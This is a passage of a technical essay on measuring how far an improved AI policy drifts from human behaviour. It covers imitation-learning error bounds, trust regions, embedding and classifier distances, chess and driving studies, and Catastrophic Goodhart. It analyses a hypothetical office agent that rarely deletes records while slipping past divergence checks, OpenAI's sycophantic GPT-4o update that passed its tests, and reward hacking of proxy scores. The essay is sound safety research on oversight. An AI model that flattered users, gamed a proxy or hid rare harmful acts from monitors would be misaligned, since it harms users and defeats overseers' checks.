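Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps per task and has a 0.001 probability of opening the wrong customer's file at each step. The chance that it never does so is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it makes the mistake at least once in 63% of tasks. With 100 steps per task, it would make the mistake in about 10% of tasks, and with 10,000 steps, in nearly all of them. If people make this mistake at one step in a million, they make it in about 0.1% of 1,000-step tasks.

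How much this matters depends on whether the agent recovers. If it notices the mistake and returns at once, it loses about one step per task on average, but if it carries on in the wrong file, everything it does from then on is ruined.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much an imitator's mistakes can add up over a trajectory. Let ε be the probability that the imitator picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters, and let the loss at each step be between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the imitator's total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. If a task is ten times longer, the excess loss can therefore be a hundred times larger for the same ε. Researchers call this pattern *compounding error*.

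*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. An imitator makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and, if it never recovers, loses all T − t + 1 steps from t onward. For the agent in the wrong file, with ε at 0.001, the expected loss is about 5 steps in a task of 100 and 368 in a task of 1,000. The loss grows less than a hundredfold only because the agent cannot lose more steps than the task contains.

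Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that quadratic growth does occur in some problems, and cite an example from 2006. A model has to predict a sequence in which each output depends on the one before. Given the correct previous output, it errs with probability ε. When it runs on its own predictions, one mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake cancels it. With ε at 0.001 and 1,000 outputs, their formula gives 284 expected mistakes, compared with one if the model is always given the correct previous output.

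They also proved a more hopeful bound, with ε measured in the situations the imitator itself reaches. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, the total extra cost is at most uTε. If the demonstrator could correct the mistake within a few steps, as with a misfiled letter, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the mistake is permanent, as with a deleted record that can't be recovered, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than the earlier one.

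Ross and colleagues keep the error small in those situations by letting the imitator act, asking the demonstrator what to do in each situation it reaches, adding the answers to the training data and repeating. This needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training, and it doesn't help in every environment. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no method avoids quadratic growth, even one that can question the demonstrator.

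Errors can grow even faster in physical control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which a lower bound on the error grows by a sixteenth with every step until it reaches a ceiling. Growth at that rate over 100 steps would multiply the bound by several hundred. The result applies to actions that vary smoothly, such as steering angles, so it does not carry over directly to an agent that picks tokens from a list.

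### Measuring the error on whole trajectories

The quadratic bound starts from an error per step and allows for the worst that could follow. A bound that starts from the error on whole trajectories does not include the number of steps. The total variation between two trajectory distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the total payoff of a task lies between 0 and R, the average payoffs of two policies can differ by at most R times the total variation between their trajectory distributions.

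Ordinary behavioral cloning can make this distance small. The log-probability of a recorded trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions plus terms for the environment, which are the same for every candidate policy. Training on the actions therefore fits the distribution of whole trajectories. If the developer chooses among N candidate policies, one of which matches the demonstrator exactly, then with n recorded trajectories the total variation distance is at most a constant times √(ln N / n), regardless of the number of steps. On Atari games, imitators' losses relative to the demonstrator fell slightly as the tasks got longer.

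The loss does not depend on task length when three conditions hold. First, the total payoff must have a fixed range, as it does when a task either succeeds or fails. If every step can earn or lose a point, R equals T and the loss can grow in proportion to length, though not with its square. Second, the set of candidate policies must not expand as tasks get longer. This condition holds when one network makes the decision at every step and fails when each step has a separate policy. Third, one candidate must match the demonstrator. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that this is often impossible, for instance because a self-driving car perceives the road differently from a human driver. An office agent has the same problem if the clerks it learned from acted on phone calls that are missing from the transcripts.

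The two analyses are compatible. An agent that errs at one step in a thousand over 1,000 steps can have a total variation of 63% from the demonstrator, so the second analysis gives only a weak guarantee for that agent. But it does show that n recordings of a longer task contain more steps to learn from, which can reduce the error per step fast enough to offset the extra length.

Pinsker's inequality is useful for setting an improvement budget. It bounds total variation by √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence. A limit of 0.02 nats per task therefore guarantees that no event's probability rises by more than 10 percentage points, however long the task is. At 10 nats per task, the bound exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing.

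### Trust regions

Methods that improve a policy in rounds have used similar bounds to decide how far to move the policy in each round. This is difficult to decide because the new policy's performance depends on the situations it will reach, while the developer's data come from situations the current policy reaches.

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed *conservative policy iteration*, which follows a candidate policy with probability α at each step and the current policy otherwise. Let A be the average *advantage* of the candidate's actions, meaning how much better it is to take them once and then return to the current policy. This average covers the situations that the current policy reaches. Let ε now stand for the largest average advantage or disadvantage of the candidate in any single situation, and let γ be the discount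 factor, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. They proved that performance changes by at least

α/(1 − γ) · (A − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)))

For small α, the gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty with its square, so a small enough update always helps if A is positive. But the updates guaranteed to help are tiny. With rewards between 0 and 1, an average advantage of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.999 (an effective horizon of about 1,000 time steps), the recommended α is 1/40,000, so the new policy follows the candidate at one time step in 40,000 on average.

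The proof covers only mixtures of two policies, and it assumes discounted rewards and a way to restart the task from chosen situations. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended it to any pair of policies by replacing α with the largest total variation between the two policies in any situation. They also derived a version with a penalty of 4εγ/(1 − γ)² times the largest KL divergence in any situation, where ε is now the largest advantage of any single action. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an ε of 1, the penalty is 39,600 times that divergence. This permits only very small steps, and nobody can check every situation, so their practical method limits the average KL over the situations the current policy visits. In their experiments, this worked about as well as limiting the maximum.

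*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gave a theoretical basis for using the average KL. If the average KL in a step is at most δ, a separately measured cost, such as damage to equipment, exceeds its limit by at most √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)². Here ε is now the largest average effect of the new policy's actions on that cost in any situation. With ε at 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, keeping this bound below 1 would require a δ of about 5 billionths of a nat. Such bounds show which quantities matter, but nobody could use them to set a budget.

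Much language-model training still uses trust-region methods, and *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) still starts from the 2015 bound. Text generation normally has no discounting, which makes 1/(1 − γ) infinite. Qi and colleagues therefore derived two versions of the bound for responses of T tokens. In the first, the penalty is proportional to T(T − 1) times the square of the largest total variation at any position. In the second, it is proportional to the expected sum of the total variations over a text generated by the old policy. The second version is usually more useful for long responses.

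Li and colleagues applied the older kind of bound to a response of 4,096 tokens with a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at any position. Under that bound, the estimated improvement could be wrong by up to 1,677, for a reward that lies between 0 and 1. Their own bounds reduce this to between 4.1 and 8.2, depending on what else the developer knows, which is still more than the entire range of the reward. They also proved that a small trajectory divergence does not limit the largest divergence at a single position. For example, if two policies differ by 1 nat in one situation and nowhere else, and that situation arises with probability q, the trajectory divergence is only q nats.

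Most developers use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which removes the incentive to change a sampled token's probability once its likelihood ratio leaves a set range. Qi and colleagues criticize this rule because raising a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 exceeds the limit, while cutting it from 0.99 to 0.8 may not, although the cut shifts far more probability. They limited the divergence instead, and training became faster and more stable. This is a good reason to change the training rule but not an improvement budget, because Policy A's total variation from the human reference is only 0.01 per task and its danger comes from one large likelihood ratio.

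Trust regions differ from an improvement budget in two other ways. First, they help the policy improve steadily on whatever reward the developer supplies, even if it is a flawed proxy. Second, they limit the distance from the latest policy, which changes with each update, so small steps can add up to a large divergence from the starting policy. If a policy's actions follow a normal distribution with a fixed spread, the divergence grows with the square of the distance between the averages. Ten steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction therefore end 1 nat from the start, rather than the 0.1 nats you would get by adding them. A developer who wants to stay near the human reference has to measure the divergence from that reference at every update.

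### The occupancy measure

Another approach ignores the order of events and counts how often a policy visits each pair of situation and action. Laidlaw and colleagues define this *occupancy measure* as

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · average of Σ γᵗ · [s_t = s and a_t = a]

where the bracket is 1 when the policy is in situation s at time t and takes action a, and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − γ makes the values sum to one. For a task of fixed length without discounting, the occupancy is simply the share of steps that the policy spends on each pair. If every pair has a fixed reward, the average reward is the sum of μ(s, a) times that reward, so two policies with the same occupancy earn the same on average.

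Two policies can take similar actions in every situation and still have very different occupancies. In the earlier example, the agent wanders into the wrong file at one step in a thousand, and people do so at one in a million. If neither ever leaves, the agent spends 37% of its steps in the wrong file, while people spend 0.05% of theirs there. Yet the probability of any action never differs by more than about 0.001 between the two policies, and the average divergence is only 0.0037 nats per step. The trajectory divergence of 3.7 nats per task reflects the change, but dividing it by the number of steps makes the change look small.

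Laidlaw and colleagues observed the same effect in a simulator of diabetes care. One policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy, because the proxy reward penalized insulin use, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. They proved that if a developer knows only that the proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, almost no penalty on the divergence between action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in the true reward. A penalty on occupancy can give such a guarantee in principle, and it did better in their experiments. However, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found that in small grid worlds an occupancy penalty often could not block hacks without also blocking real improvement.

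Conversely, two policies can have identical occupancies but different trajectories when the description of a situation leaves out the past. Suppose an important record has an original and a backup, and the situation records only which copy the agent is handling. One policy deletes each copy with probability 1%, independently. Another deletes both copies in 1% of tasks and neither in the rest. Both policies delete each copy in 1% of tasks, so their occupancies are identical. But the first destroys the record in one task in 10,000, and the second in one task in 100. The divergence between their trajectories is 0.056 nats.

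This cannot happen if each situation includes everything that came before it, as when a language model's situation is defined as the whole text so far. The occupancy then determines the policy's action probabilities in every situation it reaches, and therefore the probability of every trajectory. Laidlaw and colleagues show that penalizing occupancy divergence is equivalent to penalizing divergence in action probabilities for a chatbot that writes a single reply, with the prompt as the situation and the reply as the action. In a long task, however, counting visits to full histories is of little use because hardly any history occurs twice. Occupancy divergence is also harder to compute than trajectory divergence, which requires only the probabilities that the two models assign. Laidlaw and colleagues had to estimate occupancy divergence by training a second network to tell the two policies'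 steps apart.

The choice of what a situation includes can therefore reverse the ranking of the office agents. If a situation is the state of the records system, Policy B's unusual greetings don't affect the comparison, because the style of an email doesn't change the records. Policy A stands out instead. If its deletions come halfway through a task on average, it spends 0.5% of its steps with the records gone, compared with 0.00005% for people.

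## Behavioral and semantic distance

The state of the records system is one summary of what an agent did. More generally, a developer can describe each trajectory by a few important features, then compare how often they occur under the improved policy and under the human reference.

Token probabilities are a poor measure of behavioral or semantic distance because they track wording rather than meaning. Suppose clerks write "I've archived the duplicate" half the time and "The duplicate is now in the archive" the other half. A policy that always picks the first sentence diverges from them by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, although its readers learn the same thing. Suppose also that clerks who confirm payments insert a mistaken "not" in one email in 10,000, and the policy does so in one email in 100. This adds only 0.036 nats, about a nineteenth as much, but 1% of customers now read that their payment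 has not arrived when it has.

### Features and the data-processing inequality

The developer collects trajectories from the improved policy and from people, converts each one into a simpler description, and compares the two sets of descriptions. The description can be a set of numerical features, such as how many emails the agent sent, or an outcome category, such as "deleted a record". It can also be an *embedding*, a list of hundreds of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts that the network treats as similar get similar numbers. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) uses this method to check simulated people against real ones. For example, it compares how the two groups divide their time among activities, using total variation, Jensen–Shannon divergence and KL divergence in both directions.

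Simplifying the trajectories can reduce the divergence or leave it unchanged, but it can never increase it. This is the *data-processing inequality*, and it follows from the chain rule. Suppose every trajectory belongs to one category c, and let q_π(c) and q_p(c) be the probabilities of that category under the improved policy and the reference. Then

KL(P_π || P_p) = KL(q_π || q_p) + Σ q_π(c) · KL(P_π(· | c) || P_p(· | c))

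The developer measures the first term on the right, which is the divergence between the category frequencies. The sum is the divergence inside the categories, which the simplification removes. Neither term can be negative, so the measured divergence is never larger than the total.

For the office agent, the two categories "deleted records" and "did not" work very well. Policy B's style has nothing to do with deletion, so all of its 100 nats per task lie within the categories and are excluded from the measure. All of Policy A's 0.082 nats lie between the categories and are still counted. If the developer had instead chosen "changed the records" and "left them alone", and people changed records in 90% of tasks, Policy A would do so in 90.1%. Its measured divergence would then fall to 0.0000056 nats, because "changed the records" combines deletions with thousands of routine edits.

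A large divergence between descriptions therefore proves that two policies differ, but a small one doesn't prove that they are similar, because the description may leave out the difference. The same holds for total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The way a study describes behavior can also change its conclusions. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) examined models of human behavior that robots practice with before they work with people. Across two kinds of task and three trajectory representations, no measure of the models' quality consistently tracked how well the robots performed afterwards. The measures' values, and which model looked best, depended on the representation.

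### Distances between embeddings

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, proposed a way to compare machine text with human text using embeddings. They used GPT-2 to embed 5,000 texts from a model and a set of human texts, sorted all the embeddings into 500 clusters, and measured the share of each set that fell into each cluster.

KL divergence between the two sets of shares would be infinite whenever one set left a cluster empty. MAUVE avoids this by comparing each set with a mixture of the two, R = λp + (1 − λ)π, where p and π are now the human and machine shares. For every λ between 0 and 1 it computes the pair

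exp(−5 · KL(π || R)) and exp(−5 · KL(p || R))

The first number falls when the model writes things that people would not, and the second falls when the model leaves out things that people do write. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve that these pairs trace. It is 1 when the two sets have identical shares and near 0 when they hardly overlap.

When GPT-2 always picked the most probable token, it produced repetitive text with a MAUVE score of 0.02. The score was 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.94 with sampling that excluded improbable tokens. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, the ranking by MAUVE had a correlation of 0.95 with people's judgments of how human the text seemed. The researchers also built a deliberately bad generator, which wrote the first 15% of each text at random and then picked tokens that brought the average token probability into line with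 human text. This gibberish was closer to human text than any of GPT-2's normal output on a measure based on that average, but its MAUVE score was only 0.06.

Replacing GPT-2 with another embedding network barely affected the rankings. The test models differed broadly in quality, so the result is reassuring about differences of that kind. It provides little evidence about a policy that writes normally but does one thing differently, since changing a single word may leave a text in the same cluster.

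Other measures don't use clusters. The *Fréchet distance*, for example, summarizes each set of embeddings by its average and its spread in every direction. Two sets can match on both and still differ in shape. In Pillutla and colleagues' tests, this distance improved as texts got longer, even though longer texts tended to go off topic.

A *kernel distance* needs a function k that scores the similarity of any two texts. With x and x′ for texts from the policy, and y and y′ for texts from people, the squared distance is

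average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

The distance is zero if texts from the two sources resemble each other as much as texts from the same source do. It depends heavily on the similarity function k. If k gives nearly the same score to every pair, the distance is always close to zero. If k gives a high score only to near-copies, a small sample contains too few similar pairs to measure the distance.

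A *transport distance* is the least effort needed to turn one set of texts into the other, where effort is the share of texts moved times how far each one moves. It is useful when the sets don't overlap, because it still measures how far apart they are, whereas KL divergence is infinite whether they are close or distant. It also depends on a sensible measure of the distance between individual texts. If a payment confirmation and the same email with "not" added have almost the same embedding, the distance between them will be close to zero even though they mean opposite things.

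Grouping texts by meaning is meant to address that problem. Two texts go in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other. The two sentences about the archived duplicate share a group, and the email with the mistaken "not" goes in a different one. The developer then compares how often the policy and the people produce each group. The model's mistakes carry over into the comparison, and the method suits short answers better than long tasks. Two 10,000-token transcripts almost never imply each other in full, so someone must first decide which statements or outcomes to compare.

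### Classifiers

A developer can also train a classifier to tell the policy's trajectories from human ones. If the classifier sees equal numbers of each, the best possible rule labels a trajectory "machine" whenever it is more probable under the policy than under the reference. The accuracy of that rule is

½ + ½ · (total variation)

so an accuracy of 50%, which is pure guessing, means that the two distributions are identical. Policy C, which only uses the best-scoring tenth of human trajectories, has a total variation of 0.9. The best rule labels that tenth "machine" and everything else "human". It is right about all of Policy C's trajectories and nine-tenths of the human ones, or 95% overall.

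A trained classifier may miss differences that the best possible classifier would use. If the trained classifier's accuracy on new data is a, the total variation distance is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error, but it could be much larger. Low accuracy may therefore just mean that the classifier is weak.

High accuracy can also mislead. *SimEval-IR* (2026), a toolkit for checking simulated users of search engines, warns that a classifier may succeed by noticing how two programs format timestamps or which fields they leave blank. It therefore requires extra tests, including one in which a classifier sees only which fields are present and one in which the labels are random. The main result counts as a difference in behavior only if accuracy on both tests is close to chance.

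The classifier's training examples also affect what it learns. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) trained one on 19 behavioral features to separate real users from a basic simulator, then used it to rate better simulators. A high rating means that a simulator lacks the basic one's peculiarities, but it may still differ from real users in other ways. The paper's other test shows a language model judge one human and one simulated conversation and asks which is human. The score is how far the answer is from 50%, so a simulator also scores worse if the judge picks it as human more often than the real person.

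The danger grows when developers optimize against the classifier. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) points out that a generator can learn unnatural behavior that the classifier doesn't recognize. The paper therefore adds a *Chamfer score*, which finds the nearest simulated user for each real user and the nearest real user for each simulated one. Starting from the real users matters because a simulator could produce one convincing person over and over, so that every conversation would pass as human but most of the variety among people would be missing.

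### Predicting moves in chess

Chess has the best records of human behavior for this purpose. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) measured how often a program picks the same move as the human who played the position. They trained nine models, called Maia, each on 12 million online games from a different band of player ratings.

Ordinary chess programs predicted human moves poorly, even when weakened to human strength. Versions of Stockfish, a leading program, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, and the strongest versions were the best at predicting almost all players, including far weaker ones. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. The Maia models matched up to 52.9%, and each did best on players close to its own rating band. A program can therefore win as often as a person while making quite different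 moves.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) raised move-matching accuracy to 57.1% with Maia-3. No model can reach 100%, because people in the same position choose different moves. Suppose 60% of players choose one move and 40% choose another. A model that plays the two moves at those rates matches the actual move 52% of the time, while a model that always plays the more popular move matches it 60% of the time. Move matching can therefore give a higher score to a policy that has lost human variety than to one that has kept it.

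Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, tried to avoid this by comparing distributions. They adapted an earlier Maia model to 16 champions, then mapped each move, with the positions before and after it, onto a grid of 225 cells and compared how often the model's and the champion's moves fell in each cell. Adding a search for good moves lowered the move-matching rate from 45.5% to 26.3%, but brought the model's distribution closer to the champions', reducing the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from 0.141 to 0.101.

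The improvement is less impressive when compared with the variation in the champions' own games. Two sets of games by the same champion diverged by 0.046 on average, which shows how much samples of the same behavior can differ. The two most similar champions diverged by 0.101, the same as the searching model's average divergence from the champion it was imitating. Sogliuzzo and colleagues also warn that search may simply spread the moves more evenly over the grid.

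Search doesn't have to reduce how often a model matches human moves. When Jacob and colleagues added search to the strongest of the original Maia models they tested, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% at the best setting and fell to 52.4% at a looser one. At some of the settings that improved accuracy, the model with search also beat the model without it in over 90% of games. Advocates of a small improvement hope for this result, although it concerns typical moves.

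The standard chess test drops the rest of a game once a player has less than 30 seconds left, because hurried moves are erratic. This excludes many untypical moves. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) restored these positions and gave its model the players' clock times. The model beat Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points overall and by 4.92 points in severe time trouble. Maia-3 had not trained on such positions, but scrambling the clock times removed 4.3 of the 4.92 points, so most of the gap came from the time information. A model can therefore match people closely in ordinary play but predict their moves poorly when they are short of time.

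### Diplomacy and driving

Being predictable to other people matters a great deal in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move armies at the same time and form alliances, but it brings no direct benefit in chess. In the version of Diplomacy without messages, players can judge one another only by their moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* describes an earlier program that learned without human data. The program was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

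piKL, Jacob and colleagues' method for Diplomacy, subtracts the usual KL penalty from each player's expected result, using a model that imitates human players as the reference. The program simulates the turn many times. After each simulation, it updates a tally of how well every possible move would have done against the other players' choices, then shifts toward moves with good tallies while staying close to the imitation model. The resulting player predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation model did and was substantially stronger. Similar methods without the penalty predicted human moves badly. Later methods applied the penalty during training as well as during play.

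Driving also depends on shared conventions, and mistakes are more dangerous. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated cars by *self-play*, in which every car on the road follows a copy of the same policy. Each car gained one point for reaching its destination and lost one for colliding or leaving the road. The researchers also penalized the policy for diverging from an imitator trained on as little as 30 minutes of human driving. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) had tested the idea with 140 million steps of simulated experience, and the 2026 study used 20 billion.

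They then put each policy on a road with recorded human traffic and compared it with a leading imitation policy trained on 52 days of driving. The realism score is the Waymo measure, and a higher score means the policy drives more like the recorded drivers.

| Policy | At-fault collisions | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 2.1% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.7% | 0.725 |
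| Imitation of 52 days of human data | 1.6% | 0.755 |

The penalty made the cars drive more safely and more like people. They kept a greater distance from other cars, gave way more often and took 64 time steps on average to finish a trip, compared with 38 for cars trained by self-play alone. But a policy can be closer to human driving and less safe. The policy closest to human driving caused more than twice as many collisions as the one that used a small amount of human data.

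Rare, serious accidents fell the most. Among the collisions of cars trained by self-play alone, 23.3% exceeded 15 miles per hour at impact, a speed at which serious injury becomes much more likely. With the penalty, the share was 2.0%. Cornelisse and colleagues penalized KL(reference || improved), the direction that does little to limit new and rare acts, but the reward already subtracted a point for every collision, so safety did not depend on the penalty alone. An office agent whose proxy reward favors deletions would not get this protection from its reward.

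### The Waymo realism score

The realism score in that comparison comes from a public contest run by Waymo, the self-driving car company, and described in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023). An entrant receives about one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. For each road user, the scoring program extracts features such as speed, distance to the nearest object and whether a collision occurred. It makes a histogram of each feature over the 32 runs and looks up how probable the recorded behavior is under that histogram. The score is a weighted average of these probabilities.

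The original version had nine features, and Waymo's *Sim Agents* adds a feature for running a red light. In the 2023 contest, random movement scored 0.155 and the winner scored 0.645. Replaying the actual recording 32 times scored 0.722, which Montali and colleagues treated as a practical ceiling. They scored each scene separately because comparisons over the whole dataset, including transport distances, were insensitive in their tests. A model scored 11% higher when it produced 32 different futures than when it repeated its most likely future 32 times.

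In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse tested the score by altering recorded trajectories. Replayed recordings with no collisions or departures from the road scored 0.82. Adding one collision to every run reduced the score to 0.57, but adding a collision at every time step of a single run hardly changed it from 0.82. The program registers only whether a run contains a collision, not the number or severity of collisions. Collisions make up a quarter of the total weight, so a policy that crashes in one run out of 32 loses about 0.25/32, or 0.008 points. A policy that crashes in 1% of runs loses 0.0025 points, which a slightly better match on speed could offset.

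Cornelisse also scored a policy that copied the recordings exactly, except that it never collided or left the road. It scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. About 4% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision, almost certainly because of labeling errors, and 16% left the road. The copy that repeated these errors therefore scored better than the one that corrected them. Removing a human fault increases a policy's distance from human behavior, just as adding a new fault does, so reducing the distance can make a policy worse if the reference contains errors.

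Developers now optimize for the score. *RLFTSim* (2026) used it as the reward for reinforcement learning and reached 0.7857, according to *AutoWorld* (2026), whose own model reached 0.7865 through imitation alone. The features and weights have changed since 2023, so these results don't show that either model exceeded the old ceiling. When the measure of distance is also the reward, a high score may partly reflect what the measure misses. Montali and colleagues had already noticed entrants who filtered out simulated collisions, although real drivers sometimes crash. They added that the recordings contain few rare driving events, which limits what any comparison with them can reveal about such events.

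### A change that the tests missed

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's review did not prevent this.

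Pre-release test results, including those for behavior, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt it was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody had asked them to check for sycophancy. None of the tests used to approve releases measured it either. OpenAI trusted the test and trial results over the expert testers, which it later called the wrong decision.

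The tests compared the model with its earlier versions rather than with people, but they failed in the way the data-processing inequality predicts. They summarized each conversation by accuracy, helpfulness, safety and user approval. Flattery could increase greatly without lowering any of these, so the measured change was small and looked like progress. User approval was especially weak evidence because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward and used the same kind of ratings to judge the trial. Both the reward and the test favored flattery, so the test was unlikely to reveal the problem.

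The testers' unease shows that measures can be useful even if nobody designed them to catch a particular fault. A classifier trained to separate the old model's conversations from the new one's might well have detected the change in tone. It would not have shown whether the change was harmful, so someone would still have had to read the conversations it scored as most distinctive.

### Policy A in an embedding

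Policy A is harder to detect than a sycophantic chatbot because 99% of its tasks are normal. Its average embedding is 0.99 times the human average plus 0.01 times the average for tasks with a deletion, so the deletions move it only 1% of the way from the first average to the second.

Suppose this distance is as large as the typical distance between one human transcript and the human average. If a developer compares 1,000 transcripts from the policy with 1,000 from people, chance alone will separate the two averages by about 4.5% of that distance, more than four times the effect of the deletions. The effect could be even smaller, because a deletion may take only a few tokens out of 10,000, leaving the two kinds of transcript with nearly the same embedding. Policy B, which changes the style of every page, could easily move the average far more than the deletions do.

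The other measures do little better, even under conditions that favor them:

| Measure | Identical policies | Policy A |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel distance, if similarity runs from 0 to 1 | 0 | At most 0.014 |
| MAUVE, if deletions have a cluster to themselves | 1 | 0.999 |
| Accuracy of the best possible classifier | 50% | 50.5% |
| Share of tasks with a deletion | 0.0001% | 1% |

The first three measures weight a difference by how often it occurs, so a difference in 1% of tasks has little effect on them. Only the last row makes the 10,000-fold increase obvious. To compute that row, the developer must have thought to count deletions and must have enough transcripts to estimate how often they happen.

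## How a small KL divergence can hide a rare harmful act

A developer can detect Policy A by counting deletions, but only if they think to count them. An improvement budget also has to limit harmful acts that nobody listed. Whether a KL budget can do this depends on how much it lets the probability of any one event rise, and that limit follows from the data-processing inequality.

### The limit on a single event

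Divide all trajectories into those in which some event happens and those in which it doesn't. Let p be the event's probability under the human reference, q its probability under the improved policy, and D the KL divergence between their trajectories. The divergence between the two categories cannot exceed D, so

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

The left side is zero when q equals p and grows as q rises above it. Each budget therefore permits a highest value of q, which depends on how often people do the same thing:

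| Budget per task | People do it once in 1,000 tasks | Once in a million | Once in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.82% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| 0.1 nats | 3.7% | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| 1 nat | 22% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |

An act's rarity among people does little to limit how often the policy can commit it. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the policy can commit an act that people commit once in a billion tasks more than half as often as it can commit one that people commit once in a million. A rougher version of the limit, q ≤ (D + ln 2)/ln(1/p), depends on the human rate p only through its logarithm.

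The log-ratio is also large only in the tasks where the event happens. If the improved policy makes deletions 10,000 times as likely, each task with a deletion has a log-ratio of 9.2, but only one task in 100 has a deletion, so the average is small.

A KL budget could in principle be tight enough to prevent this, but it would leave no room for useful improvement. To guarantee that deletions stay below ten in a million tasks, the budget would have to be 0.000014 nats per task. That is about enough to shift a single choice between two equally common greetings from 50/50 to 50.3/49.7.

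### The policy that reaches the limit

A policy uses its whole budget on one event if it multiplies the probability of every trajectory containing the event by q/p and that of every other trajectory by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Relative probabilities within each of these two groups stay the same, so all of the divergence comes from the change in the event's probability, and the inequality becomes an equality. Policy A has this form, with multipliers of 10,000 and 0.99. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the multipliers are about 11,900 and 0.988.

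Such a policy is hard to recognize because its transcripts without a deletion have exactly the same distribution as human transcripts without one, and when it does delete records, it does so the way people do.

An agent can't always reach the limit, because it controls only its own actions. Suppose people delete records mainly after a certain kind of request. The agent can respond to such a request differently, but it can't make customers send it more often. A chatbot that writes one reply to a given prompt doesn't have this constraint, because it picks every token of the reply.

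Using samples to estimate the divergence doesn't solve the problem. If we sample 100 tasks from the policy whose deletions account for 0.1 nats of divergence, there is a 30% chance that none contains a deletion, and the estimate is then close to zero, as it was for Policy A. With one deletion in the sample, the average log-ratio is 0.082, and with two it is 0.176. The average depends only on how many deletions the sample contains, so it detects them no better than a person reading the same 100 transcripts would.

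### Catastrophic Goodhart

Policy A exploits one event with a high proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that for some rewards there are infinitely many such events, and that the KL divergence needed to exploit them can be as small as you like. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. The result depends on how quickly large values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. Financial returns are a common example. Very large values are much rarer in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal.

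If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference and has a finite average, then for any target M and any positive number ε, some policy has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence below ε.

The proof constructs the policy. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t. Each of these responses earns more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average. If F(t) is the reference's probability of exceeding t, the divergence is at most about

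(c/t) · ln(1/F(t))

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so raising the threshold shrinks the divergence toward zero while the gain stays at least c.

Suppose F(t) is 1/t³ and c is 10. With a threshold of 1,000, 1% of the policy's responses have a reward above the threshold, compared with one in a billion under the reference, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, only one response in 100,000 has a reward above the threshold, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. The average reward still rises by at least 10. If F(t) were e^(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

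The policy in the proof, like Policy A, has one likelihood ratio above the threshold and another below it. The exact formula for exponential reweighting doesn't apply to these rewards, because the average of exp(r/β) under the reference is infinite at every temperature and so the rescaling constant doesn't exist.

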